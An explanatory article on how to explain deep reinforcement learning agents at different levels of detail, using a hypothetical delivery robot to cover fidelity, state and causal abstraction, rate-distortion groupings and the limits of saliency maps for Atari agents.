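# Explaining deep reinforcement learning agents at different levels of detail and in unforeseen events

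## What an explanation of a trained agent has to cover

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for what follows, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that score well. Researchers have used this method to train agents that play Go and Atari video games and agents that control robots. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network holds what the agent has learned, which makes the agent hard to understand. An engineer can watch it act and inspect every number in its network, and still not know why it acted as it did.

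Explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply the missing reasons for a trained agent's actions. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trace much of the interest in the field to an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and finds that researchers don't agree on how to classify them. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, recall a famous example of an agent's unexplained action from the matches between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators and changed the course of the game. David Silver, a DeepMind researcher, reportedly had no insight into the move either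 until he had gone through the program's calculations.

### States, actions, rewards and values

An imaginary delivery robot carries parcels through an office building. On most trips it drives through a certain doorway, but it stops when a person is standing there. At each time step, the robot's software describes the situation by the robot's position, its speed, its distances to the nearest obstacles, and whether and where a detector has found a person. This description is the state, *s*. The robot then takes an action, *a* (drive on, turn, or stop), and receives a reward and a new state. It earns 10 points for a delivery, loses 0.1 points at every time step, and loses 50 points for a collision, which also ends the run. The sequence of states and actions in one run is a trajectory. The rule that picks an action in each state is the policy, π.

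Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over the whole run. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. The value of a state, V^π(s), is the total the agent can expect from *s* onwards if it follows the policy π. The value of an action, Q^π(s, a), is the total it can expect if it takes *a* in *s* and then follows π.

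In an example with invented numbers, γ is 1 and the robot is in front of the doorway, 20 time steps from its destination. If the doorway is free, driving on is worth 10 − 20 × 0.1 = 8 points. If a person is there and the chance of an immediate collision is one in five, driving on is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−50) = −3.6 points. If the person usually leaves within ten steps, waiting loses 1 point and leaves 7, so a policy that maximises value makes the robot stop.

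The robot does not start out with these numbers. In Q-learning, a common training method, it begins with arbitrary estimates and corrects them after every step by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where *r* is the reward just received, *s′* the new state, the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available there, and α sets the size of the correction. In a very small world a table could store one estimate for each pair of state and action, and anyone could look up the row for the doorway. Distances and speeds vary continuously, though, so no table is large enough. Deep reinforcement learning puts a neural network in its place, which takes the features of the state as input and outputs the Q-values, or the action directly. The network also returns an answer for states that the robot never visited in training. But there is no longer a row for the doorway: the same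 weights produce the behaviour in every state at once.

### Why a sequence is harder to explain than a single answer

Many explanation methods come from work on classifiers, programs that attach a label to an input. *From Features to Actions* (2026) describes that setting as a fixed mapping y = f(x), where an explanation covers one input and one output. An agent instead produces a trajectory, which succeeds or fails as a whole. The robot's stop looks like ten wasted time steps when viewed alone, but the delivery succeeds because of it.

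The steps also depend on one another. The robot faces the doorway because of its earlier turns, and its current action partly determines which states it will meet next. Dazeley and colleagues add that similar-looking states can call for different actions, so an explanation for one state does not carry over to a similar one as readily as it often would with a classifier.

Researchers do apply the classifier methods to single steps. Feature attribution, which scores each input by its influence on the output, will identify the person detector as the input that mattered for the stop. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that this leaves out how the action contributes to the agent's long-term objective and how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (July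 2026) likewise treats feature importance as something that only partly carries over to agents. A fuller explanation has to cover both causes and consequences, and *Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025) does so for a Mario-game agent that hunts down an opponent. The experimenters recorded 500 runs frame by frame, distinguished phases by whether a power-up and the opponent still existed, and used a separate causal model for each phase.

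Baier and colleagues also argue that, besides the agent's decisions, an explanation may need to cover the algorithm that produced them (for example, why training made the robot so cautious) and the environment as the agent's model represents it, including any mismatch between that model and the world.

### How the level of detail varies

"Level of detail" covers several separate choices. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pulls apart two of them. Granularity is how finely an explanation cuts up behaviour: into single actions, into trajectories, or into skills such as passing through a door. Scale is how far in time or space the explained behaviour extends. A log of every action on a whole trip combines fine granularity with large scale; the word "waiting" for ten time steps does the opposite. For the delivery robot, the choices look like this:

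| What varies | Fine | Coarse |
|---|---|---|
| State features | Every distance reading and detector output | "Doorway free" or "doorway occupied" |
| Time | One action at one time step | "Waits, then delivers" |
| Region of behaviour | The one state in which the robot stopped | All doorways on all trips |
| Agents | Each robot in the building separately | The fleet as one unit |
| The network's computation | Single units and weights | The network as one rule from input to output |

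Leaving out state features can mean omitting them from a depiction of the agent's behaviour or removing them from the agent's input. An analyst who draws an aircraft's path on a flat map omits altitude, but the agent still used altitude to fly. If the analyst instead blanks out altitude in the network's input, the agent receives different information and may fly differently. Vouros distinguishes the two operations because only the second reveals what the agent's behaviour depends on.

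To explain an agent's behavior at a coarser timescale, someone has to choose which events to describe. *LM-X* (2026) presents a robot controller that outputs, along with each action, predictions of its progress and of coming events. If the designers label events too densely, the predictions describe only short runs of ordinary actions and are no longer abstract. Transitions without a label never appear in the predictions.

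Several robots are easier to explain when a central controller runs them, because their actions can be treated as a single joint action. If each robot follows its own policy, each needs its own explanation, and one robot's behaviour becomes an event in the explanation of another's. Vouros separates inspecting a network's internal elements from explaining the policy. A chart of unit activity can be accurate and still give no information about when the robot stops.

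Researchers most commonly distinguish explanations by the region of behaviour they cover. A local explanation covers one decision in one state, while a policy-level explanation describes how the agent behaves across many states. A policy-level explanation can come from a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the policy. Saulières counts 34 works on surrogate policies, half of which use decision trees, which are branching lists of yes-or-no questions that end in an action. A surrogate's fidelity is the share of tested states in which it predicts the action that the policy takes. Milani and colleagues caution that even when fidelity is high, the user is still reading an approximation and not the original policy. Local and policy-level explanations can also overlap, because a single path down a decision tree gives a local explanation of a single decision.

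Suppose the robot stops in front of a person. At the level of state features, the explanation is that the detector registered a person 1.2 metres ahead, and that without this reading the network would have output "drive on". One level up, in terms of consequences, the explanation is that stopping had an expected total of 7 points and driving on had −3.6. At the level of the policy, it is that the robot drives through free doorways and stops in front of occupied ones.

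All three explanations can be accurate and still mislead. The detector reading might suggest that the robot stops whenever a person is 1.2 metres away, although in a wide corridor it steers around people. The two totals might suggest that the robot predicts this particular person will leave, but the 7 is only an average over what usually happened. The policy-level sentence is the easiest to remember, but it doesn't tell a technician how close the robot gets before it brakes.

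### Levels of intention are something else

*Levels of explainable artificial intelligence for human-aligned conversational explanations* (Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues, 2021) uses "level" differently. Its levels, adapted from the study of animal behaviour, describe how much intention an explanation attributes to the agent. A zero-order explanation describes a reaction, for instance that the robot stopped because its sensor registered a person. A first-order explanation gives the agent's current goal or disposition, for instance that the robot is delivering something fragile and has switched to a cautious mode. A second-order, or social, explanation refers to what the agent predicts others will do, for instance that the robot stopped because it expected the person to step forward. A cultural explanation refers to what others expect of the agent, such as a custom in the building that machines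 give way. The paper also includes a meta-explanation, which describes how the explanation itself was produced.

None of this determines the level of detail. An engineer can describe the agent's goal for the next two seconds or for the whole trip, and can describe its reaction in terms of one sensor or fifty.

A coarser description of the robot can always be given, whether or not it is true, but an explanation at a higher level of intention is available only if the agent has the mechanisms for it. Dazeley and colleagues offer a simplified framework for the usual agent with one preset goal, and it contains only zero-order explanations. The delivery robot described so far is such an agent. It has learned that stopping near people earns reward, but nothing in its design represents what a person intends. An explanation that it stopped out of consideration might please the people in the corridor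 but would be false.

### Three tests of an explanation

Fidelity, the simplest test of an explanation, measures how closely it matches the agent's policy. It is easy to compute and needs no human participants, which may be part of why *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) finds an overwhelming preference in the field for measures of fidelity and performance. But fidelity is not enough, because a copy of the neural network would match the policy in every state and explain nothing. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "fidelity" differently, for scores that come from removing the features or states an explanation marks as critical and measuring how far the agent's performance falls. These scores test whether the marked features or states cause the agent's performance, so they are not comparable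 with a share of matched actions.

Another test is whether the explanation lets a person predict the agent's behaviour. This depends on the person's mental model, their working understanding of how the agent operates. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) says that a good mental model lets someone understand the agent's behaviour, but predicting it takes a very good one. Gyevnar and Towers discuss what to ask people to predict at different levels of detail. Asking for the next action is simple, but participants may guess it, and in runs of hundreds of actions it shows little about their grasp of the whole. To test understanding of the overall goal, experimenters can train several agents on different reward functions, some of them absurd, and have participants pick the right goal from a list. Sub-goals lie in between and suit long runs best, but researchers have no objective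 way to establish an agent's true sub-goal, so they may have to label sub-goals by hand.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues tested explanations by asking participants to predict what the agent would do next. Four of the tasks used a chain of causes that participants had already seen, with different values, and four others required them to combine chains from different examples. According to Vouros, the study had 120 participants, and the causal explanations improved prediction over the tested baseline but had no statistically significant effect on trust. People can therefore get better at predicting an agent without trusting it more, which is one reason to measure prediction instead of asking how satisfied they feel. Researchers disagree about how to classify this measure. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022)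 classifies it as subjective because it involves human judgement, while Gyevnar and Towers classify it as objective because it records what people do.

An explanation can pass both tests and still name the wrong cause. Suppose only people blocked the doorway in the recorded trips. "The robot stops for people" then matches the policy perfectly, and anyone who has heard it will predict the next stop. But the network may have learned to ignore the person detector and stop whenever the gap is narrower than 70 centimetres. The recordings cannot distinguish between these explanations, so someone has to intervene, for example by narrowing the gap with a coat stand. If the robot stops for the coat stand, the explanation was wrong about the cause.

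The same gap exists in systems designed from the start to provide explanations. *LM-X* acknowledges that its predictions of progress may rest on correlates such as camera motion or the visibility of the robot's hand, and that a well-formed prediction of the next event does not prove that the intention it expresses determined the action. Milani and colleagues are most wary of fluent explanations from systems that learn from human examples how to justify an action, because these can raise trust in the agent without being based on how it decides.

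### A crowd and a glass door

An explanation that passes all three tests on ordinary trips may still fail on an unusual one. Two kinds of novelty should be treated separately because they need different remedies.

One day a crowd fills the doorway. The robot's state description can represent this, because the detector reports six people instead of one and the distance readings are short on every side. The situation is unfamiliar because such states are rare or absent in the agent's training data. The network will still output an action, but the explanation may not predict it. A surrogate can't guarantee a correct prediction. Milani and colleagues note that it is based only on the states and actions in the example runs, and so may not be robust to novel situations. Engineers can at least test for this in advance by writing down the crowded state, feeding it to the network and comparing the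 network's action with the one the explanation predicts.

Then the building's owner installs a glass door. The robot's sensors do not detect the glass, and its state description has no entry for a transparent barrier, so a closed glass door and a free doorway produce the same state. The policy picks its action from the state alone, so the robot drives on and crashes into the door. The door is an unforeseen event, meaning an event for which the model has no variable. More testing of the kind that helps with crowds would not reveal it, because no combination of values for the existing variables represents a glass door. The explanation "the doorway was free, so the robot drove on" even has perfect fidelity at the moment of the crash. Baier and colleagues list accounting for events that the system's model did not capture among the field's open questions.

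An event can also be unforeseen only in the design of the explanation. If the robot's state were a camera image, the network might learn to respond to reflections in the glass and brake in time. An explanation with only the terms "free" and "occupied" would then have to record that the robot stopped in front of a free doorway.

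## When a coarser description of an agent stays true

An explanation that describes a doorway only as "free" or "occupied" sorts every state the robot can meet there into two groups. It leaves out everything that varies within a group, such as the person's distance and the width of the gap. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A grouping that predicts the robot's next action may be useless for predicting a whole trip, and even an explanation that predicts the whole trip may be wrong about the cause.

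### Grouping states and counting matches

A grouping is a function φ that assigns each state *s* to an abstract state φ(*s*). Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines state abstraction this way and gives the example of rounding a continuous quantity up to the next whole number. The explanation then predicts one action, *e*(φ(*s*)), for each group, and its fidelity is

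F = Σ d(s) · 1[e(φ(s)) = π(s)].

The sum runs over all states, and d(s) is the share of recorded time steps that the robot spends in *s*. The bracket is 1 if the prediction matches the policy's action and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an explanation groups all states close to the door as "near the doorway" and predicts that the robot drives on in all of them. If the doorway is clear in 80% of the time steps that the robot spends there, the explanation scores 0.8 within the group, and it is wrong every time a person is present. The error is even harder to see in the score for a whole trip. If the robot spends 5% of its time near doorways and the explanation is right everywhere else, F = 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99. Scoring each action separately reveals the error, because near the doorway the explanation gets every "drive on" right and every stop wrong.

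No other single prediction would do better. With one prediction per group, the best choice is the action the policy takes most often there, so the group's score can't exceed the fraction of the time the policy takes that action. Only splitting the group can raise the score. In this example, splitting it into "near a clear doorway" and "near an occupied doorway" raises the score to 1. Splitting never lowers the best score an explanation can reach, since both halves can keep the old prediction. Judged by fidelity alone, there is therefore no reason to stop splitting until every state has its own group, at which point the explanation is a copy of the policy.

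### The chance of moving from one group to another

Predicting more than the next action requires knowing which group the robot will enter next. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. Let *g* and *g′* be two groups, and let w(s) be the share of its time in *g* that the robot spends in state *s*, so that the weights within *g* add up to 1. To find the chance of moving from *g* to *g′*, take each state in *g*, add up its chances of leading to any state in *g′*, and average the results with the weights:

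T_φ(g′ | g, a) = Σ w(s) Σ T(s′ | s, a),

where the outer sum runs over the states *s* in *g* and the inner one over the states *s′* in *g′*. This is Abel's abstract transition function. For a description of one particular policy, π(s) takes the place of *a*, because the robot may act differently in different states of the same group.

To illustrate the averaging, suppose the robot needs one time step to pass a clear doorway. If a person is standing there, the robot waits. The person has a 0.1 chance of leaving at each step, so a wait lasts ten steps on average. The robot finds a person there on one arrival in forty. Forty arrivals then take about 50 time steps, 40 for driving through and ten for waiting. The doorway is clear in 80% of these steps, as before, so the robot's averaged chance of leaving the group "near the doorway" at any step is 0.8.

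If the building gets busier and one arrival in ten meets a person, forty arrivals take 80 steps, half of them spent waiting, and the averaged chance falls to 0.5. Only the weights have changed, since the robot's policy and the chance that a waiting robot can soon drive on are the same as before. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) points out that an agent which sees only the groups cannot calculate the averaged model, because it doesn't know the weights. An analyst can estimate them from recorded trips, but the estimate and the fidelity score are then specific to those trips.

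Grouping the robot's states can also remove the Markov property, which holds when the present state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the next state. When the robot has just arrived at the doorway, it drives through at once in 97.5% of cases. If it has already waited one step, a person must have been there, and the chance that it can drive through at the next step is only 10%. The figure of 80% is correct only as an average over both situations, and using it makes long waits look much rarer than they are. In the averaged model, one arrival in 3,125 leads to a wait of five steps or more, while the true figure is about one in 61.

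Abel describes the same loss of memory in a grid of cells that represents a wide hallway. If a grouping merges a whole row of cells into one state, that state no longer contains the agent's sideways position, and no Markov model of the groups can track which column the agent comes out in on the other side. He adds that the agent can still plan well with such a model, because its sideways position doesn't affect how to reach the exit.

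The averaging does no harm if every state in *g* has the same total chance *q* of leading into *g′*, because the weighted average is then *q* whatever the weights are. If this holds for every pair of groups, the grouped process is also Markov. Splitting the doorway group into "clear" and "occupied" meets this condition here, because the robot always drives through a clear doorway, and an occupied doorway becomes clear with a chance of 0.1.

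A grouping can predict its own next group well and still be too coarse. For example, a map with the single group "somewhere in the building" predicts its next group perfectly. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that when agents choose their own grouping by how well it predicts its own labels, a grouping that merges states with different best actions can score very well, and the data the agent then gathers never refute it. Their remedy is to judge all candidate groupings against a common target outside the labels, and they use value as that target. For an explanation of behaviour, the obvious target is the action that the policy takes.

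### How errors accumulate

If its errors are independent, an explanation that is correct for 95% of single steps has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of being correct for 20 steps in a row. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance is 82%. A 90% chance requires about 99.5% accuracy per step.

Independence is a strong assumption, and without it the share of runs explained without error can be much higher or lower than the per-step score raised to a power. With a 5% error rate, an explanation might make exactly one error in every run of 20 steps and so get no run entirely right. Or it might fail at every step of 5% of the runs and make no errors in the other 95%. The doorway errors are clustered like this. In forty passages, "it drives on" is wrong at about ten time steps, all in the one passage where the robot waits. So an analyst who cares about whole trips should count the trips explained without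 error instead of estimating their number from a per-step score.

These figures also apply only when each prediction starts from the robot's true state. If someone uses the explanation to simulate a trip, each prediction starts from the last predicted state, so one error can carry over into the next prediction. For example, if the explanation wrongly predicts that the robot will drive on, the simulated robot is soon in the next corridor while the real one is still waiting for the person to move. Other errors may not last, since the robot may end up in the same spot a few seconds later whether it passes a table on the left or the right.

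A coarser timescale can help because it requires fewer predictions. If four phases such as "crosses the lobby" replace the 20 steps and each prediction is still 95% accurate, the chance that all four are right is 81%. But the phases may be harder to predict than the steps.

### What different groupings preserve

Most of the theory of state abstraction is meant to help an agent plan or learn faster by ignoring irrelevant detail, not to explain the agent's behavior. The problem is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of states, actions, rewards and the chances of moving between states. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) divides the many groupings that researchers had proposed into five classes, according to what two states must have in common to share a group. Where a class is defined by the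 optimal policy, this means the policy that earns the most reward, which is not necessarily the one that training produced.

| What the grouping preserves | Two states may share a group only if | Is the best plan over the groups also best in the original problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and dynamics | Each action earns the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading into each group | Yes |
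| Action values under all policies | Each action has the same value in both, whichever policy the agent follows afterwards | Yes |
| Optimal action values | Each action has the same value in both if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
| Best action and its value | Both have the same best action, with the same value | Yes |
| Best action only | Both have the same best action | Not always |

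Each condition in the table implies the ones below it, so a grouping that preserves the dynamics also preserves everything listed below the dynamics. Conditions further down allow larger groups but preserve less.

The last row says "no" because grouping states by best action can remove information needed for earlier choices, even though the agent needs only the best action in each state. Suppose the best action in two corridors is "drive forward", but one corridor ends three steps from the delivery point and the other ends 30 steps away. A grouping by best action may merge them. At the fork before the corridors, both turns then lead to the same abstract state, so a planner can't tell which way is shorter.

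In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman compare three ways of grouping states in a small grid world. Each state has two position coordinates, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, at a cost that depends on the current colour, and another changes the counter at a fixed cost. The grouping that preserves all optimal action values has to keep the colour, because the colour affects the value of the colour-changing action, even though the agent has no use for that action. The grouping that preserves only the best action and its value drops the colour and keeps both coordinates. The grouping that preserves only the best action needs just one coordinate, but planning with that coordinate alone gives a suboptimal policy.

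Exact equality is rare in large problems, so Abel also studies groups of merely similar states. If the optimal action values of any two states in a group differ by at most ε, planning with the groups loses at most 2ε·R/(1 − γ)² in value, where R is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. The guarantee weakens quickly as γ approaches 1 and future rewards count for more. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100. An ε of 0.001 limits the loss to 20, but an ε of 0.01 gives a limit of 200, which is useless because it exceeds that maximum. Similarity also doesn't carry over from pair to pair. State A may be within ε of B, and B within ε of C, while A and C are too far apart to share a group. Abel avoids this problem by dividing the range of values into fixed intervals and grouping states whose values fall into the same intervals.

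Kandemir and Çelikok obtain a comparable limit for runs of a fixed length *H* with rewards between 0 and 1. The part due to differing dynamics is ½H²η, where η measures how much the chances of reaching the various groups differ between states in the same group. Over 20 steps, this part allows a loss of 2 of the 20 available points when η is 0.01, and all 20 when η is 0.1. They also prove that the full limit is tight up to a constant factor, so a better proof couldn't remove the growth with the square of the length.

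### Equal values and different reasons

None of these five classes guarantees a true explanation of a trained agent. Suppose a robot 50 centimetres wide is controlled by the network that has learned to ignore its person detector and stop whenever the gap is narrower than 70 centimetres. Clear gaps of 65 and 90 centimetres are then equivalent for the task, with the same rewards, consequences and optimal values, so even the strictest grouping in the table may merge them. But this robot stops at the first gap and drives through the second, so a description of the merged group is wrong about one of them. The theory covers which differences a planner can safely ignore, but a trained network may respond to differences that are irrelevant to its task, and an engineer may need to find those.

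To be faithful, a map of behaviour must group states according to the robot's actual policy, π. The policy should choose the same action in every state in a group, which makes a fidelity of 1 possible. That action should also lead to any given group with the same probability from each of those states, which makes the map Markov and independent of the visit weights. Meeting both conditions exactly may take nearly as many groups as there are states, so the algorithms that build such maps use looser conditions.

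Values can hide differences between whole policies too. *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2022) compares policies by the actions they choose, the transitions they cause, and their values. Two policies that choose the same actions also cause the same transitions and have the same values, but the reverse doesn't hold. A policy that steers a robot left around a table can have the same value in every state as one that steers it right. A surrogate with the same values as the agent may therefore behave quite differently.

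In small grid worlds, Zhang and colleagues also measured how far apart pairs of policies were by each standard. Comparing actions could miss a difference in outcome, and comparing values became uninformative as they added randomness to the environment. Comparing transitions separated the policies in all the settings. This suggests that comparing transitions is useful for telling policies apart, though the experiments were not about explanation.

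The robot may take the same action in every state of a group, but for different reasons. For example, it may stop in front of a person and in front of a closed fire door, and both stops may be worth 7 points. Grouping states by best action and value may then put these states together. "It stops" would be true of the whole group, but "it stops because a person is there" would be false of the states with a fire door.

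### Making the same change in both descriptions

Changing a variable can show whether it causes an effect or merely accompanies the cause. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) uses such changes, called interventions, to test whether a coarse model is faithful to a fine one. A causal model here is a set of variables with an equation for each, together with given background conditions (the context). An intervention overrides the equations of some variables and fixes their values. A function τ maps each state of the fine model to a state of the coarse one.

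After an intervention in the fine model, there are two routes to a coarse result. One is to work out the consequences in the fine model and translate them. The other is to translate the intervention and work out its consequences in the coarse model. The coarse model passes if both routes lead to the same result, in every context and for every intervention that the test allows:

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)).

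M_L is the fine model, M_H is the coarse one, *u* is the context, and *i* is the intervention. τ_U translates contexts, and ω translates interventions. Beckers and Halpern add two safeguards. Every state of the coarse model must correspond to some state of the fine one, so that the coarse model can't contain possibilities of its own. ω also has to follow from τ, because choosing freely which interventions match could hide real differences.

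Suppose the robot measures the free space to the left and right of its centre line, x₁ and x₂, in centimetres. The coarse model uses only the total width W = x₁ + x₂ and has one rule, which is that the robot drives on if W is at least 70. Suppose also that on all recorded trips the robot approached the doorway exactly in the middle, so x₁ and x₂ were equal.

In the case that passes, the network drives on when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 70. If an engineer sets the readings to 50 and 10, the fine model adds them to get 60 and the robot stops. The matching change in the coarse model is to set W = 60, which also makes the robot stop. Every other pair of readings with the same sum gives the same action, so the two models always agree on the action.

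In the case that fails, the network counts the left side double and drives on when 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 105. Nobody could have noticed this on the recorded trips, because the two readings were equal. Equal readings reach 105 at 35 and 35, a width of exactly 70, so the coarse rule has a fidelity of 1 for this network as well. With readings of 50 and 10, the network's sum is 110 and the robot drives on, whereas the coarse model predicts that it stops. No other rule about W would repair the model, because readings of 40 and 20 also give a width of 60, but the network's sum is then 100 and the robot stops. Beckers and Halpern warn against this kind of merging, in which settings with the same total lead to different outcomes.

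Some changes have no clear counterpart in the coarse model. For example, fixing x₁ at 30 and leaving x₂ alone doesn't determine W. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes such a change as only a partial intervention on the high-level variable. In a voting example from Beckers and Halpern, 99 voters form three groups of 33, and the coarse model contains each group's total. Both models can represent running an advertisement, but only the fine model can represent forcing one voter to vote yes. Likewise, an explanation that treats a fleet of robots as one unit can pass every test about changes to the whole fleet without covering a change to a single robot.

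Whether a coarse model passes thus depends on which interventions the test allows. Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with a falling object. The fine model's variables are speed, height and mass, and the coarse model's are kinetic and potential energy. If the test allows changing the mass alone, the coarse model fails. Any pair of energies is still possible once the mass is fixed, so the change translates into no intervention on the coarse model, yet it alters both energies. If the test allows only changes that set speed, height and mass together, the coarse model passes.

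Allowing very few interventions makes the test easy to pass. Beckers and Halpern construct two unrelated models that each count as a faithful version of the other under an earlier, looser definition, because the comparison covers a single context and changes no variables. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a case in which a coarse model has lost one of the causal links and still passes with the same allowed interventions. Scoring an explanation on recorded trips is also an easy test, because nobody intervenes. For an agent in a simulator, there is little reason to rely on recorded trips alone, because an engineer can set the robot's readings to 50 and 10 as easily as to 30 and 30.

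The fine model can also be the neural network itself, with its internal units as variables. According to *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), Geiger and colleagues were the first to use causal abstraction to interpret AI models. Their method, the interchange intervention, runs the network on two inputs and copies selected internal values from the first run into the second. If those values represent the coarse model's variable "width", the second run's output should change as the coarse model predicts for the first input's width. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger and colleagues propose causal abstraction as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network.

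### Trading size against error

A finer grouping makes fewer errors and takes more words. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, puts both costs on one scale. The rate is the amount of information about the original state that the abstract state retains. The distortion is the average harm done by what is lost. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, builds groupings that minimise a sum of the two, which for the grouping of states alone is

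rate + β × distortion.

Increasing β favours many small groups over a few large ones, so β controls the level of detail.

If distortion is the share of wrong predictions, keeping the doorway group whole gives a rate of zero and a distortion of 0.2. Splitting it into "clear" and "occupied" removes the errors but adds 0.72 bits on average, since the doorway is clear 80% of the time. Of these two options, splitting is better when 0.2β exceeds 0.72, that is, when β is above 3.6. If the analyst counts each missed person as 50 errors, splitting is better once β exceeds about 0.07, so the choice of distortion measure can matter far more than the choice of β.

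Rosas's own distortion, which suits planning, adds the difference in reward between two state-action pairs to the discounted difference in where they lead. It would separate clear doorways from occupied ones, because driving on has very different consequences there, but it would be zero between clear gaps of 65 and 90 centimetres, even though the trained robot behaves differently at them. Using the method for explanation therefore requires including the policy's behaviour in the distortion.

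The method can also group actions, which matters when the same behaviour requires different commands. In Rosas's walking example, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is planted and the left leg when the right is planted. Likewise, "it goes round the person" can describe the robot whether it turns left or right. Measuring the fidelity of that description requires comparing grouped actions, because the formula would otherwise count a correct description as an error half the time.

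Rosas splits the error in an agent's value estimates into two parts to decide when the agent should refine its grouping during learning. The learning error comes from not yet having solved the simplified problem, and the abstraction error comes from the simplification. The total error is at most their sum divided by 1 − γ. Once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, more practice with the same groups reduces the total error little, and the agent should move to finer ones. In tests on small problems with finite lists of states and actions, Rosas reports near-optimal performance with much of the state and action information removed. The tests measured control, and involved neither human readers nor a trained deep network to describe.

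The bound on the total error depends on the state that the grouping represents worst. The optimisation minimises an average over states and actions to reduce computation, so Rosas has to add conditions under which a small average also limits the worst case. Without them, a grouping can have a small average error and still merge the rare states in which somebody is standing in the doorway.

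## Explaining one decision by its inputs, rewards and consequences

A local explanation covers a single state, so it never has to merge states that the policy treats differently. It still leaves things out, and methods differ most in how much of the future they omit. A saliency map covers only the current input. Other methods describe what follows the decision, organized by type of reward, time step, the states the agent will visit, or the later decisions that make this one worthwhile.

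### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours an image by how strongly each region influences a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for game-playing agents by blurring a frame one small region at a time. The altered frame is

I′ = (1 − M) · I + M · A,

where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is highest at the centre of the chosen region and fades out around it. The network processes both frames, and the region's saliency is

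S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²,

where u is the list of scores that the network turns into a probability for each action. Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 × 80 frame takes 256 blurred copies. The same calculation with the network's value estimate in place of u gives a separate map for value. A grey patch would be simpler than a blur, but it adds edges and colours that the network may respond to.

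Suppose the delivery robot steers by camera and sees a person in the doorway. Its network gives "drive on" a score of 1 and "stop" a score of 3. Blurring the person changes the scores to 2.5 and 1.5, so the robot would now drive on, and S = ½ (1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.25. Blurring the far end of the corridor instead changes the scores to 2.5 and 4.5. The saliency is again 2.25, but the probabilities of the two actions stay the same because they depend only on the difference between the scores. A region can therefore be bright on the saliency map even if blurring it doesn't change the action.

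Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to revise their account of an agent that plays Pong. The agent won over 95% of its games against the built-in opponent, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return, and it seemed to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen before aiming at the top. In the maps, almost nothing except the agent's own paddle was salient before the shot, and even the ball wasn't. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of moves. But the method blurs only the current frame, and this network has a memory of earlier frames, so low saliency could also mean that the network had already picked up the ball's path.

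### Testing the claims that people draw from the maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers about deep reinforcement learning. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing claims that an experiment can refute. Each claim should specify which objects are salient, what learned representation this implies, and what behaviour that representation produces. The experimenter then moves or changes those objects in the game and checks whether the saliency changes accordingly. Changing the game's internal state produces a screen that the game could really show, whereas a blurred patch never occurs in play, so a network's response to it may be arbitrary. Atrey and colleagues tested three claims this way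 using Toybox, a version of several Atari games whose internal state experimenters can set.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side. The tunnel was salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, moving the bricks sideways should have moved the saliency with them. Instead, the tunnel's saliency weakened when the bricks were shifted left and strengthened when they were shifted right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

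In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The experimenters fixed the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Each change altered how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died sooner, while the saliency of the score stayed close to the original pattern. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how much a particular change would harm the agent's performance.

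In Amidar, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency was weak, although enemies had also seemed more salient when they were close, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations for the five enemies lay between −0.30 and 0.12. When the experimenters changed the enemies' positions, the correlations lay between −0.06 and 0.04.

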